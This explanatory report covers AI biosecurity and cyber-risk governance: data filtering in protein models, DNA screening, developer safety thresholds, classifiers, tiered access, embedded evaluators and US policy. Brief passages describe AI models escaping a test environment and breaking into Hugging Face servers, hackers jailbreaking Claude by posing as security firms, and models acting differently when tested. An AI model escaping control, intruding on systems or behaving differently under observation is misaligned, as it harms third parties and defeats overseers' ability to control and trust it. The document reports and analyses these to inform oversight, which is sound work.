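A developer who wants to release a model openly can try to keep it from learning about dangerous organisms by removing the relevant examples before training, which is called *data filtering*. Some developers have cited data filtering as a reason why releasing a model's weights is acceptable, according to UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

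To test this, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on all the available proteins and others on data without viral proteins. They then compared how well the models predicted missing parts of proteins and the effects of mutations, among other things.

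Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins, as intended, and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. It also worked better in larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, filtered models gained 99% of the usual improvement in predicting mutations in non-viral proteins, but only about 36% for viral ones (95% interval 13% to 60%).

But the protection was cheap to undo. Training the filtered models further on the missing data restored the lost ability, for at most about $80 of computing even with the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might protect much larger models better, but the models tested were already typical of those biologists use.

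An attacker with the data and the skill could also get round any filter by training a new model from scratch. By a common rule of thumb for computing needs, this would cost roughly $19,000 for the largest of these models at the same prices, so a filter can't force such an attacker to pay more than that.

Both of AISI's October studies suggest that access to data may matter more than access to the finished model. Restricting data also makes it harder to develop vaccines and recognise outbreaks, because researchers need information about dangerous viruses to do both. It doesn't affect data that people have already downloaded. In Epoch AI's survey, about 46% of biological models came with their training data, twice the share that came with open weights.

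### Screening DNA orders

Many companies make DNA to order for research laboratories. *Synthesis screening* means checking whether an order matches part of a dangerous organism or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. A match doesn't always lead to a refusal, since a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to place the order.

Screening orders has an advantage over safeguards on AI models because it works the same way whether or not the customer used a model. It also happens at the point where a digital design becomes physical material. But it protects only against orders placed with companies that screen, and if screening is voluntary, those companies can lose customers to others that don't.

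Governments have been moving from voluntary screening towards firmer rules. In 2024 the White House issued a framework that made buying only from companies that screen a condition of federal research funding. It did not cover private buyers without that funding. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, and two months later his AI Action Plan called for enforcing the funding condition rather than relying on companies' own assurances. Britain published voluntary guidance for companies and their customers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty, but it needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law.

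How well a legal duty to screen works depends on the software that companies use. Most screening software checks for similarity to known dangerous sequences. AI design models could make that check less effective, because they can propose a protein that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence.

Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four screening programs whose makers had recently updated them to deal with this problem. The test used short fragments of AI-altered versions of proteins of concern. Two programs reliably detected fragments as short as 50 DNA letters, which is better than the American framework's standard. The other two improved after further updates.

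This result is encouraging for the threats the developers knew about, but it is weaker evidence about future design models, which may produce sequences that look less like anything in the databases. Horvitz therefore called for urgent work on other screening methods. Software could, for example, predict what a protein would do, which would make similarity to known sequences less important, but the predictions would have to be accurate enough to avoid delaying thousands of harmless orders.

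## How do developers turn test results into release decisions?

The leading AI developers publish *safety frameworks* that name the abilities they consider dangerous and describe how they will respond when a model has one. Most of these frameworks rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of measured ability at which the developer thinks a model needs stronger protection. A model that crosses a threshold can usually still be released with extra safeguards. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability "Critical", the highest level in its framework, and still launched the model in September 2026.

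### The usual procedure

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the work of its Google DeepMind laboratory, is a good example of how developers get from a test to a decision:

1. **Choose the risks.** Google has four categories: CBRN weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research or undermines human control.
2. **Write the thresholds.** Staff work out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then set the threshold at the least ability a model would need.
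3. **Test the model.** Testers give it the tools and computing power that a real attacker might use, and compare its abilities with the thresholds.
4. **Add safeguards.** If the model has reached a threshold, staff add protections such as filters and user verification, and test how easily people can get round them.
5. **Decide.** Staff assess the risk that remains and write a *safety case*, an argument that it is acceptable. An internal governance body must agree before the model's release.

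Google also sets *alert thresholds* slightly below the main ones, so that it has time to prepare. Suppose danger begins at 70 points on some test and the alert threshold is 60. If each new model gains about 8 points, one of them will trigger the alert before any model becomes dangerous. But if progress speeds up, one model could score 55 and the next 80, with no warning in between. Google therefore allows for more frequent tests or a lower alert threshold when models improve quickly.

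The last stage leaves the most room for judgement. Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have misused similar models and what rival models can do. If another public model is equally capable and has few safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk.

That reasoning is sound for a single release, but it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone. Two companies could even justify their releases by each citing the other's. Anthropic uses the same kind of argument but requires further approval when it relies heavily on it. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve risk assessments. If comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit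 Trust, must also approve the assessment.

### The thresholds compared

The table gives the main thresholds in the companies' own words. The OpenAI entries come from *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which uses the same two general levels for hacking and biology.

| Developer | Cyber | Biological and chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use catastrophic weapons. A second threshold covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed for new ones |
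| OpenAI | High: "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm". Critical: "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm" | The same two levels |
| Google | "Provides sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks", adding to expected harm "at severe scale" | Gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", adding to expected harm "at severe scale" |

Anthropic's row has no entry for hacking because the company has set no level of hacking ability at which it must respond. This is surprising, because its Mythos model did more than any other to make hacking an urgent concern for governments. Besides the two weapons thresholds, Anthropic has one for AI systems that could sabotage important work and one for AI that automates research. It can still assess hacking in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months.

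Anthropic's two weapons thresholds concern different attackers. The first covers people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree who want to make a known weapon. The second covers well-funded teams that want to develop a new weapon, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, and would otherwise need to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. Google has one main threshold and a lower one, added in April 2026, for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

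The companies measure uplift against old technology. Google compares its models with a world without generative AI, and for its second threshold Anthropic uses a world with only the best models of 2023. A new model can therefore cross a threshold even if it adds almost nothing to what people could do with last year's models. The companies compare a model with its current rivals later, when they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

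None of the three companies has a separate threshold for infrastructure. Google's cyber threshold doesn't mention it, so an attack on a power grid would count only as a "high impact" cyberattack. OpenAI's Critical level concerns the ability to break into many well-protected systems, which could include a power company's. Anthropic mentions energy, but as a field in which automated research might upset the balance of power between countries. A plan for a physical attack on a substation, like the ones the GAO's investigators got from chatbots, fits none of the thresholds in the table.

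### The biological safeguards of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company could no longer rule out that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, though it had not established that it could. OpenAI took a similar step in July. It had warned in June that its coming models might pose a biological risk, and it then rated ChatGPT Agent "High", according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

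Both companies added safeguards without proof that their models were dangerous, because unnecessary safeguards inconvenience some biologists, whereas a dangerous model without safeguards could contribute to an epidemic. The company may not find out that its model was dangerous until afterwards.

Anthropic (2026) still publishes the plan for these safeguards that it wrote in October 2024. It had four layers:

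- Access controls decide which safeguards apply to which users.
- *Classifiers*, AI models trained to recognise dangerous material, check the user's request and then the answer as the main model writes it, so they can stop the answer partway through.
- Slower monitoring looks for anything the first check missed. A cheap model might scan every conversation and pass suspicious ones to a more capable model.
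- A response team looks for *jailbreaks*, which are techniques for getting round safeguards, and retrains the classifiers to block them.

Anthropic was most worried about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer almost any dangerous question. Someone could post it online and let many people use the model without its safeguards. The company considered this more likely than theft of the model, which helps explain why it put so much effort into classifiers.

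The laboratory trial held that summer found no clear benefit for novices, so the safeguards may have been in place before the danger existed, at least for people with no training. But the trial couldn't rule out a moderate benefit, so its result doesn't show that the decision was a mistake.

The standard "we can't rule it out" becomes less useful when models do well on almost every test, because it then applies to all of those models. Anthropic ran into this problem with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had foreseen the difficulty when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, and had promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published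 the Opus 4.6 report along with its decision.

OpenAI made a similar change for hacking. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Axios reported that in December the company began planning as though every new model might reach the High level. Eight months later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that, based on recent tests and expert opinion, the company could not rule out ability at the next level, Critical, in Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI announced this the day after reaching the conclusion, but that gave defenders only about a month's notice before the launch.

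### Mythos, Fable and the November pause

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the general public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software.

Anthropic seems to have made this decision without a threshold for hacking. Its current policy has none, and the published record of changes since February 2026 doesn't mention removing one. The case is therefore evidence that a company can act cautiously when its framework doesn't require it. It also suggests that the framework was a poor guide to what the company would do about the most important risk it faced that spring.

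The restriction on this class of model lasted nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). Unlike a refusal, this gives a programmer whose harmless question triggers the safeguard an answer, though perhaps a worse one. An attacker whose request triggers it gets only the help that the weaker model would give. But the method depends on recognising dangerous requests, so the stronger model will answer one that is disguised well enough.

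On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its filters, or "misuse classifiers". CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company separately limited its staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

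A filter that was good enough for one model can be inadequate for the next, even if it works exactly as well as before:

successful attacks = attempts × share that get past the filter × chance that the model succeeds

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and the filter stops 95% of them, so 50 get through. If the model succeeds at 10% of those, there are 5 successful attacks. If a better model succeeds at 60%, there are 30, and the filter would have to stop more than 99% of attempts to bring the number back to 5. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer may have to delay a model because its filters are too weak, even if the model's own test results are as expected.

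The pause delayed some product launches. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), it was meant to let safety measures keep up with development. But Anthropic sets the standard the filters must meet, and it will decide when they have met it.

### Why hacking requests are harder to filter

A software engineer who wants to know whether a flaw is serious may ask a model to write code that exploits it. An attacker may ask for the same thing in the same words, so no filter can tell the two requests apart by reading them. The user's explanation helps little, because anyone can claim to be a defender. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign got Claude's help by telling it that they worked for security firms.

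Legitimate requests are also far more common than malicious ones. Suppose 10,000 people ask for a working exploit and 100 of them are attackers. A filter that stops 90% of the attackers and wrongly stops 10% of the others would block 90 attackers and 990 legitimate users. About 92% of the people blocked would be legitimate users, and 10 attackers would still get an answer.

Legitimate and dangerous uses of knowledge overlap in biology too, but less than in hacking. A vaccine researcher may need to know what makes a virus spread, but few people have a good reason to ask how to make one more dangerous. A developer can therefore block a narrow group of topics without affecting most biology students. Blocking dangerous hacking skills would affect more legitimate users, because those skills are a large part of ordinary security work.

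Mistakes also have different consequences in biology and cybersecurity. An attacker who gets past a biology filter still has to do the laboratory work, whereas a working exploit is ready to use. But blocking too many security requests leaves flaws unrepaired, while attackers can turn to an open-weight model that doesn't refuse.

The available defences also affect how closely developers guard their models. Google recommends the same level of protection against theft for models that cross its cyber and CBRN thresholds. It bases the CBRN recommendation on how hard it is to build defences against some of these weapons. It argues that the drawbacks of stricter security for models capable of hacking probably outweigh the benefits, because automated defences could limit the damage if someone stole one.

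### Identity checks and tiered access

A request often doesn't reveal the user's purpose, so developers look at who is asking. In a system of *tiered access*, the public gets a model with all its filters, while approved users get one with fewer restrictions. A hospital's security team might have to prove its identity and describe its work before the model will write exploits for it. Project Glasswing was an extreme version in which only approved organisations got access.

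Anthropic's 2024 plan was to approve partners based on whether they were trustworthy and whether their proposed use was beneficial. Anthropic's current biology safeguards also let trusted users bypass some classifiers. When it introduced this approach, Anthropic required less testing of the safeguards for trusted users than of those for the public, and relied more on controlling and monitoring trusted users' access.

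An identity check confirms who someone is, but not what they intend to do. An employee of an approved company could misuse the model, and a hacker could steal the employee's login. Approved accounts are attractive targets because they give access to a less restricted model. If a developer approves 10,000 accounts and hackers take over one in 1,000 each year, ten accounts will be compromised annually. Developers therefore still need to monitor approved accounts.

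The burden falls most heavily on people who do useful work outside large organisations. A bank has lawyers and compliance staff who can complete an application, but a student who looks for flaws at weekends or a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may have no employer to vouch for them. Researchers in some countries may not qualify however good their work is. Even successful applicants lose time, which matters when attackers are working on the same flaw. They may also have to tell the developer what they are investigating, which could be difficult if the flaw is in the developer's own products.

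A developer could reduce these problems by accepting several kinds of evidence, such as a record of responsibly reported flaws, and by allowing appeals. It could also grant limited permissions, such as letting maintainers test only their own programs. Each of these measures takes staff time and gives attackers something else to fake, but relying on employers alone would exclude many people whose help software makers need.

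### Can companies mark their own work?

Critics object that the companies write the thresholds, run most of the tests, judge the results and can change the rules. The history of Anthropic's policy partly supports this objection. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. In February 2026 the company replaced that promise with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone.

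Anthropic argued that if a careful company stops while others continue, the world may be less safe, because the least careful developers then set the pace of development. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument has some force, but any developer can make it, including the least careful. Anthropic promised to delay if it had a clear lead over its competitors, or if they all had strong safety measures. The November pause shows that it would sometimes hold back when neither condition was met, but a voluntary pause doesn't assure outsiders that it will do the same with the next model.

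The timing of some changes also looks bad. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it announced that the standard now applied to Claude Opus 4. The company argued that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the biological risk. That may be right, but it would be easier to believe if an outside body had had the power to approve or reject the change.

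The critical essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the framework as a weak commitment and raises concerns about its thresholds, especially the one for hacking. A developer can meet a vaguely worded standard by interpreting it generously, without revising it.

Some revisions strengthen a framework. In April 2026 Google added its lower CBRN threshold and recommended stronger protection against theft, although *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that it was the first version to appear without a press release. Some early rules also proved too rigid. After a year, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that other rounds had omitted some basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It concluded that its three-month deadline encouraged rushed work and extended it to six months. A government agency might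 have made the same change, but it would probably have had to justify it to someone else first.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) proposed that every frontier developer admit *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes him admitting that in Anthropic's own long safety reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

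Outside testers have usually seen only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some dangers. A company may use a model internally for months before the public sees it, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The risks also depend heavily on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Outsiders can't check these procedures by sending questions to the finished model.

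Anthropic gave six people from the evaluation group METR this kind of access in October. They have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said METR would publish its own assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove certain information, such as customer data or details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified. Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, whose expertise in biology bears more directly on the weapons thresholds.

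Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued a month earlier that METR was too small and too close to the company for the job, and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges pointed out that an accountant with such ties to a client would have to step aside. The right to publish addresses part of this criticism, because readers would learn of a serious disagreement. But six people are still too few to examine a large company, and Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

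OpenAI's scheme is more limited. In November it made agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. These projects could reveal a good deal about loss of control, but they won't show whether a filter stops hackers or whether a biological threshold is set at the right level.

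Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but judged that the scheme fell short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed its project, and that other researchers warned it might be unable to reach a firm conclusion. Apollo could speak about the narrowing because it had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work in public.

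Evaluators need good methods as well as access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, stressed that they need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Tests are hard to repeat when the evidence is confidential and only one group has seen it.

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Crossing a biological threshold doesn't trigger that requirement, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time. Reviewers can only criticise the company's reasoning and recommend changes, and the chief executive and the safety officer, or in some cases the board and the trust, decide whether to release the model.

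## What can governments require, and who does the testing?

The United States government asks developers to let it test their most capable models before release, but no federal law requires them to agree. California and the European Union have binding rules, and New York's take effect in January 2027. These laws mainly make developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They don't require government approval before a release, and they leave most of the testing to developers.

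### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 provides for testing models only on their hacking ability. The order, published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

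A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify for the NSA's label. This may matter little for the leading general-purpose models, which tend to be strong in both biology and hacking. But officials cannot use the label to judge a model's biological risk, and the scheme does not cover specialised biological design models.

The Commerce Department's centre had been testing frontier models since 2024, but the order doesn't mention it. The department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST.

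A developer who chooses to take part can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no length for the partners' access, so the 30 days don't determine when the public gets it. A developer could follow the order by giving the government and then the partners 30 days each, releasing the model after two months, or by giving them a week each and releasing it after two weeks.

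An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it, because he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes his adviser David Sacks, who called the change a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. Thirty days is enough to run tests that already exist. In UK AISI's hardest cyber range, the slower of the two models that succeeded typically took less than two days. But AISI spent five months building that range, so a month would be too short to design a test for an unexpected ability.

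#### The clearinghouse and small operators

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws. If ten companies scan the same program with similar models, its maintainers may receive ten reports of one flaw while other programs go unscanned. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real and decide which repairs to distribute first.

The White House announced GOLD EAGLE on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline for forming it. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the secrecy of these programmes, the White House named no participating company and cited no legal authority.

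Companies share details of flaws more readily if doing so can't expose them to lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives them that protection, but it lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. When the clearinghouse launched, the protection was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a senior official said that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The Congressional Research Service also warned that a central store of sensitive information about models and threats would attract hackers.

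The order directed CISA to make security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", easier for small operators to obtain. It also directed the White House budget office to look for existing grant money, but only for applicants developing AI that detects flaws, so any money found would go to toolmakers rather than small operators.

### How voluntary is the scheme?

Under one clause, nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model. This stops officials from basing a licensing system on that section but doesn't limit any other legal power they have, so it is narrower than the explicit prohibition described in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Another clause prevents companies from enforcing the order in court.

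Officials used one of those other powers ten days later, on 12 June. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Protect Democracy says the government had never used this authority to control access to an AI model. The government first let unnamed trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all the controls on 30 June. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute, according to Defense One, so the controls interrupted work at the agency responsible for judging such models.

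Later that month OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. Officials approved the customers one by one, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The report also cites Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's CSET, who called the arrangement a system of "soft compliance". Ji thinks a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

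A developer can't refuse the NSA's assessment either. Breaking Defense quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, as writing, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The label creates no legal duty, but a company that withheld a model after the NSA had classed it as a powerful hacking tool would risk another export directive.

This threat may persuade companies to cooperate, which partly addresses the Congressional Research Service's concern that a voluntary scheme fails if major developers stay out. But the threat is a poor substitute for a rule. In June, Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond and no published standard it could use to argue that its safeguards were good enough. Without a standard, officials could also treat a company they favoured more gently, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

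### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. The next day it showed the framework to representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Attendees were reportedly still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so some details may have remained open.

Three people told Axios that officials did not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* notes one argument for secrecy, which is that tests related to national security could contain classified information. That is a good reason to hide the benchmark, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, but a weaker reason to hide the procedure. The White House acknowledged that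 the framework was unclassified, and an official said only that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The framework's best-known detail is its reported exemption for open-weight models, which three people described to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption was easy to defend at the time because open-weight models were months behind the best closed ones, and the most advanced open-weight models were Chinese. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to give the NSA a model under a voluntary American scheme.

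The exemption is harder to justify for an American open-weight model. Its developer can't recall it after release, so testing it beforehand matters more than it does for a closed model. The exemption also becomes riskier as open-weight models improve. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable in hacking ability to Mythos 5, one of the models the government had blocked in June.

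The White House generally left smaller companies and open-source developers out of its discussions, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Large developers can therefore prepare for a review whose rules their future competitors haven't seen. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still secret on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), which also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter to Britain, whose testers depend on early access to American models.

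#### The lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four agencies for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies, the terms of participation and the legal basis. It made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records, and did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. By then no agency had produced a document, and the Office of the National Cyber Director had said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), the group asked the court to order the records released by 30 September. It argued that each new model passed through a review the public could not examine in time, and that Congress needed to understand the clearinghouse before deciding whether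 to renew its legal protections.

The complaint calls the programme a "secret de facto regulatory regime", but that is one side's description, and some of its claims, including the one about OpenAI's agreement, rest on the group's beliefs rather than on documents. The group's case for disclosure is stronger than its case that the programme is unlawful. A purely voluntary arrangement may need little legal authority, but nobody can tell how voluntary this one is without seeing the terms. If the group wins, the court would order the release of records but would not strike down the framework.

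One of its examples is an incident in July 2026, when AI models under test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into servers belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. By late August both OpenAI and outside investigators had published detailed accounts. But because of the secrecy, researchers trying to prevent a repeat still can't tell whether the government's review checks for this behaviour. A benchmark of hacking skill could show that a model can break into a server, but not whether it might do so without being asked.

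### Who could check the NSA?

The NSA has expertise that few civilian agencies can match, along with secret knowledge of how foreign hackers work. It also has its own uses for the models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One cited reporting that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Because the agency hacks as well as tests, its interests are mixed. It may want a powerful model to remain available, and it may prefer to keep some of the flaws it finds secret. Kosiba did not say whether any company had yet supplied an unreleased model through the new programme.

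The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. If the benchmark has a mistake, nobody outside the agencies involved can catch it. The paper proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from its federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff. It names four candidates, run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

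These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess, which makes them more independent of the industry than most private evaluators. They are less independent of the government, because all four work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The NSA itself sponsors the candidate at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The centres could catch a technical error in the benchmark, but would find it hard to resist political pressure from the department that pays them. Adding an assessor would also use up some of the 30 days.

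The second part of the proposal is easier to carry out. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A regional power company could then see whether it qualified and challenge a refusal. No public criteria exist now, so a company that doesn't get early access can't tell whether the reason was weak security or a lack of connections.

### The Commerce Department's testing centre

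The United States already has a civilian testing body, CAISSI, but it has little money and no settled leadership. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, CAISSI's $10 million would cover 40 people, with nothing left for laboratories or equipment. Its British counterpart, AISI, has about eight times as much money. Running the models costs less than paying the experts who build the tests or, in biology, holding trials with human volunteers. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run in AISI's hardest range cost $168, so a hundred runs would cost under $17,000.

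The centre hired a director in April 2026, and the administration fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has also been its acting director, ABC News reported. An acting director who also runs NIST has less time to negotiate with companies and less standing to refuse a White House request.

CAISI has agreements with most of the leading American laboratories, which give it wide access to their models despite its small budget. Its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered major models before and after release, but did not provide for publishing the results. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

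A month later the administration told the centre to pause its public reports while officials implemented the new order, according to unnamed sources cited by The Wall Street Journal and relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. Budd (2026) argued that published findings help other researchers, and cited the centre's reports on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which had warned American businesses about a foreign product.

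The halt was only partial. In July the centre and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. If that pattern continues, the US government will tell Americans more about foreign models than about the American models most of them use.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics quoted by ABC News feared that political staff might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen at once. Publishing the centre's reports would help readers tell the two effects apart, because they could compare its conclusions with results from AISI and private evaluators. With few reports published, changes in its conclusions would be hard to detect, and even an honest reassuring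 result would carry less weight.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". ABC News noted in November that the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies keep their promises.

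Leading companies had made voluntary safety promises under Biden too, so the approach has support from both parties. A company may find a public promise harder to abandon, especially if it is about to sell shares and wants to avoid a scandal. But it can be criticized for breaking the promise only if somebody discovers the breach. The government body best placed to discover breaches has largely stopped publishing, and the outside evaluators who now work inside some companies are there with those companies' agreement.

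### Would California's law cover an attack on the grid?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American law written specifically for frontier models. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it and explain how they test for catastrophic risk, including how they use outside assessors. The law doesn't set a pass mark or require an outside assessment. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

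Much depends on the definition of *catastrophic risk*, which has two parts. The model must contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The harm must also come about by one of these routes:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
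- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose that AI helps someone cause a blackout in which 60 people die. The harm is large enough, but whether the definition covers it depends on how the attack happened:

| How the blackout happened | Route under SB 53 | Covered? |
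|---|---|---|
| Saboteurs used a chatbot to plan a physical attack on substations | None | No |
| A hacker used an AI agent and approved each important step | Probably none, because a person was supervising | Probably not |
| A hacker gave an agent the goal and left it to work alone | Cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | Yes |
| An agent evaded its user's control and shut down the grid | Evading control | Yes |

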